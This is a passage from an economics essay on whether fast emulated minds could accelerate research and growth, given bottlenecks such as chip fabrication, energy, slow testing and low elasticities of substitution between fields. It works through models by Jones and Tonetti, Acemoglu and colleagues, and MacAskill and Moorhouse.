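The solutions are 835 for the thinking field and 175 for the laboratory field. The thinking field advances 4.8 times as fast as the laboratory field, instead of 100 times as fast. Even modest spillovers therefore bring the two speeds much closer together.

But this assumes that the laboratory field can use borrowed ideas immediately. If its researchers have to test each idea at their usual pace, their field still speeds up only 10-fold, and the thinking field advances 80 times as fast. A biologist who only wants to know a protein's shape can use AlphaFold's prediction immediately, but a company that wants to sell a drug still has to test the drug at the usual pace.

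Progress in algorithms may be closely tied to progress in hardware. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, Hanson points out that algorithms have improved at a rate within a factor of two of hardware's. Huge companies develop hardware through tightly coordinated research, while algorithms come more from small groups who watch and copy each other. He thinks such different processes would be unlikely to produce such similar rates without a common cause. One possible cause is that faster computers let programmers try methods that used to be too slow. If that is the cause, emulated programmers would soon have to wait for better hardware.

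### Tools and materials from other industries

Most industries also buy their tools and materials from others. In *Bottlenecks*, Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2024) found that industries whose suppliers advance at more uneven rates tend to have slower innovation and productivity growth. They estimate that American manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast between 1997 and 2007 if progress had remained as even across industries as it was between 1977 and 1987.

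*Comment on "Bottlenecks"* objects that this account does not explain the main shifts in American productivity growth since the Second World War. Growth slowed after the early 1970s, sped up in the mid-1990s and slowed again in the mid-2000s. The objection casts doubt on unevenness as an explanation of national growth, but a lagging supplier could still hold back an industry. Emulations might also make progress far more uneven than in the period these economists studied.

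### From a chip design to a chip factory

Chips depend on several industries. Suppose a new chip for an existing factory takes 18 months of design work and two trial batches of three months each. The designers decide what the chip should do, arrange its circuits and check them in simulation. The factory then makes masks, which carry the circuit pattern, and builds the chip layer by layer. After testing the first batch, the designers correct their mistakes and order the second.

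Kilo-ems could do the 18 months of thinking in 13 hours, plus whatever time the simulations took to run. The two batches would still take six months, so the project would take about six months instead of two years, a fourfold speed-up. If the designers checked their work so thoroughly that the first batch succeeded, the project would take three months, an eightfold speed-up.

Design could get furthest ahead of manufacturing where the factory already exists. Emulations could produce thousands of specialised chip designs for the same production line, each suited to a different kind of work. These might bring large gains for a while, but eventually they would make about the best possible use of the transistors the factory can make.

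Better transistors may need new materials, and somebody has to make and test samples of them. Toolmakers then have to build machines that can shape the materials precisely, and a chipmaker has to install the machines and learn to run them reliably. Designers could plan ten generations of chips in the meantime, but the later plans would rest on guesses about materials that nobody had made.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the lead time for power plants and high-tech factories at one to three years, excluding permit delays. The fastest example it gives is Tesla's factory in Shanghai, which took ten months. If a chip factory takes two years to build and the economy doubles every year, the economy will be four times as large when the factory opens as it was when construction began. If the economy doubles every month, it will be about 17 million times as large.

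The second case is hardly possible for an economy whose workers run on chips. If the economy doubled every month and chip factories took as long to build as they do now, builders would have to start enough factories today to supply an economy millions of times larger. Factory construction would therefore have to become much faster, along with chip design.

### Products that need several technologies

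An electric car needs a motor, a battery and somewhere to charge, so a much better motor is of little use when the battery is flat. Chicago Booth's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns* describes how clean energy laws revived carmakers' interest in electric vehicles in the 1990s, and how the US government was still putting billions into batteries and charging after 2009.

For two equally important technologies with performance *A* and *B*, the standard formula is

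output = (½ × *A*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × *B*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. If σ is 0.5, this is the harmonic mean from Benjamin Jones's model of research, 2 / (1/*A* + 1/*B*). Both technologies start at 1, so output does too. If *A* rises to 1,000 and *B* stays at 1, output is 2 / (0.001 + 1), or just under 2.

| Elasticity | Output if *A* improves 1,000-fold | Output if *B* also improves 10-fold |
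|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 1 | 32 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 166 | 224 |
| 2 | 266 | 303 |

When the elasticity σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of *A* × *B*. At low elasticities, a tenfold gain in the slow technology is worth far more than the thousandfold gain in the fast one, but at an elasticity of 2, the tenfold gain adds only 14 percent.

The right elasticity to use depends on how broadly we define the product. A better motor cannot replace a battery, so the elasticity within an electric car is very low. But if batteries stay poor, travellers can take electric trains, which get their power from a wire, so the elasticity for travel as a whole is higher. Over time, engineers can also raise the elasticity by redesigning products and cities to need less of whatever is improving slowly.

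An economy can also produce more with a slow technology without improving it. Suppose σ is 0.5 and half of all workers and machines produce with each technology. After *A* improves 1,000-fold, the best plan is to keep about 3 percent of all workers and machines on *A* and put the rest on *B*. Output then rises 3.8-fold, instead of doubling as it would if none of them moved. An economy of emulations can also add workers and machines. If its power stations never improved, it could still build ten times as many.

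Some slow fields would hardly matter to the fast ones. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. He gives producing energy and moving goods as examples of bottleneck work, and literature and hospitality as examples of supplementary work. By the same reasoning, a shortage of electricity could stop an emulation economy from growing, but a lack of progress in hotel management would not.

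### The weak-links model

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this arithmetic to the whole American economy. (Charles Jones, not Benjamin Jones, also worked on the Bloom study.) In their model, producing anything takes many tasks, and a firm gives a task to machines once they can do it more cheaply than people. Because machines improve much faster than people, the tasks that people still do become the weak links that limit output.

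They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Most of the estimates they cite for capital and labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and they treat these as an upper limit for tasks because the estimates also reflect firms moving tasks from people to machines.

To measure past automation, they had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken them over in each decade. For private business as a whole, the automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. Combining this with official productivity data, they calculate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If automation had gone only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum would fall to 0.1 points, so the result depends heavily on ChatGPT's judgement.

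The model also gives a simple formula for an extreme case. If tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy became infinitely productive and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by 2 percent if the elasticity of substitution between software and everything else were 0.5. Jones and Tonetti estimate that all the thinking people do for pay makes up about a third of the economy. Making it infinitely productive would raise output by less than a fifth with an elasticity of 0.3, by half with 0.5, and to 3.4 times its current level with 0.75.

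Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up research, which leads to more automation. If AI follows past patterns, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. If some do, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is half a percent a year.

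In Charles Jones's talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), a newer run of the faster case reaches 13 percent growth by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects automation sooner than Jones does and so predicts at least 30 percent growth by then. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI developers to differences in how seriously they take weak links.

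These growth forecasts do not apply to an economy of emulations. Jones and Tonetti's weak links are tasks that only people can do, and people cannot be manufactured. Emulations could do the desk work immediately and the manual work once they had suitable robots, and factories could make as many of both as the economy could afford. This is closest to the case in which machines take over every task and growth explodes. The arithmetic behind the forecasts still applies, but the weak links would be things like chip factories, energy and slow tests.

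### Progress in a field and its contribution to growth

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that overall progress is an average, so the slowest field does not set its pace. They think a century of progress in a decade is possible even with no progress in medicine or particle physics, if mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation advance enough.

At any one moment, a field's contribution to growth is roughly its rate of improvement multiplied by its share of the economy, and overall productivity growth is the sum of these contributions. But the shares change as the fields advance. In the example with two technologies, suppose *A* doubles ten times while *B* stands still.

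| Elasticity | Rise in output from *A*'s first doubling | Rise in output from *A*'s tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 1 | 41 percent | 41 percent |
| 2 | 46 percent | 95 percent |

An engineer working on *A* would see the same rate of progress in every row, but with an elasticity of 0.5, the tenth doubling adds almost nothing to the economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede in a footnote that rising productivity can shrink a sector when demand for its product does not grow much as the price falls. Their example is agriculture, which once employed a large part of the American workforce and now produces less than 1 percent of the country's output.

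How much this weakens MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument depends on the fast fields' share of the economy. On their figures, a century of progress multiplies productivity about 3.5-fold. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, with an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely productive fast fields could produce that gain alone only if they began as at least 71 percent of the economy, or 47 percent if workers and machines could move freely to the slow fields. Mathematics and computer science make up far less than that. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore need either an elasticity above 1 or considerable progress in fields such as energy and manufacturing.

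Hanson can also be right that fields help each other, because ideas and tools from one field affect how fast another can advance. A shortage of complementary products mainly affects how much an advance is worth. It slows the advance only if owners move their researchers elsewhere.

The history of computing fits this distinction. Jones and Tonetti report that productivity in the American computer industry grew by 12.8 percent a year from 1987 to 2017, a rise of more than 40-fold. At the 1.2 percent a year that private business has averaged since 1950, it would have risen 1.4-fold. Yet the share of business income that went to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones as saying that people now have about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers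 of the early 1970s on their desks, but are not 100 million times as productive.

Computers improved about ten times as fast as the average technology for three decades, even though slower fields limited how much better computers did for the economy. This is good evidence that a wide gap between fields can last, but weaker evidence that emulations could make the gap much wider, because chipmakers spent those decades building new factories and buying better machines. Chip designers a thousand times as fast would need their suppliers to provide such factories and machines much sooner.
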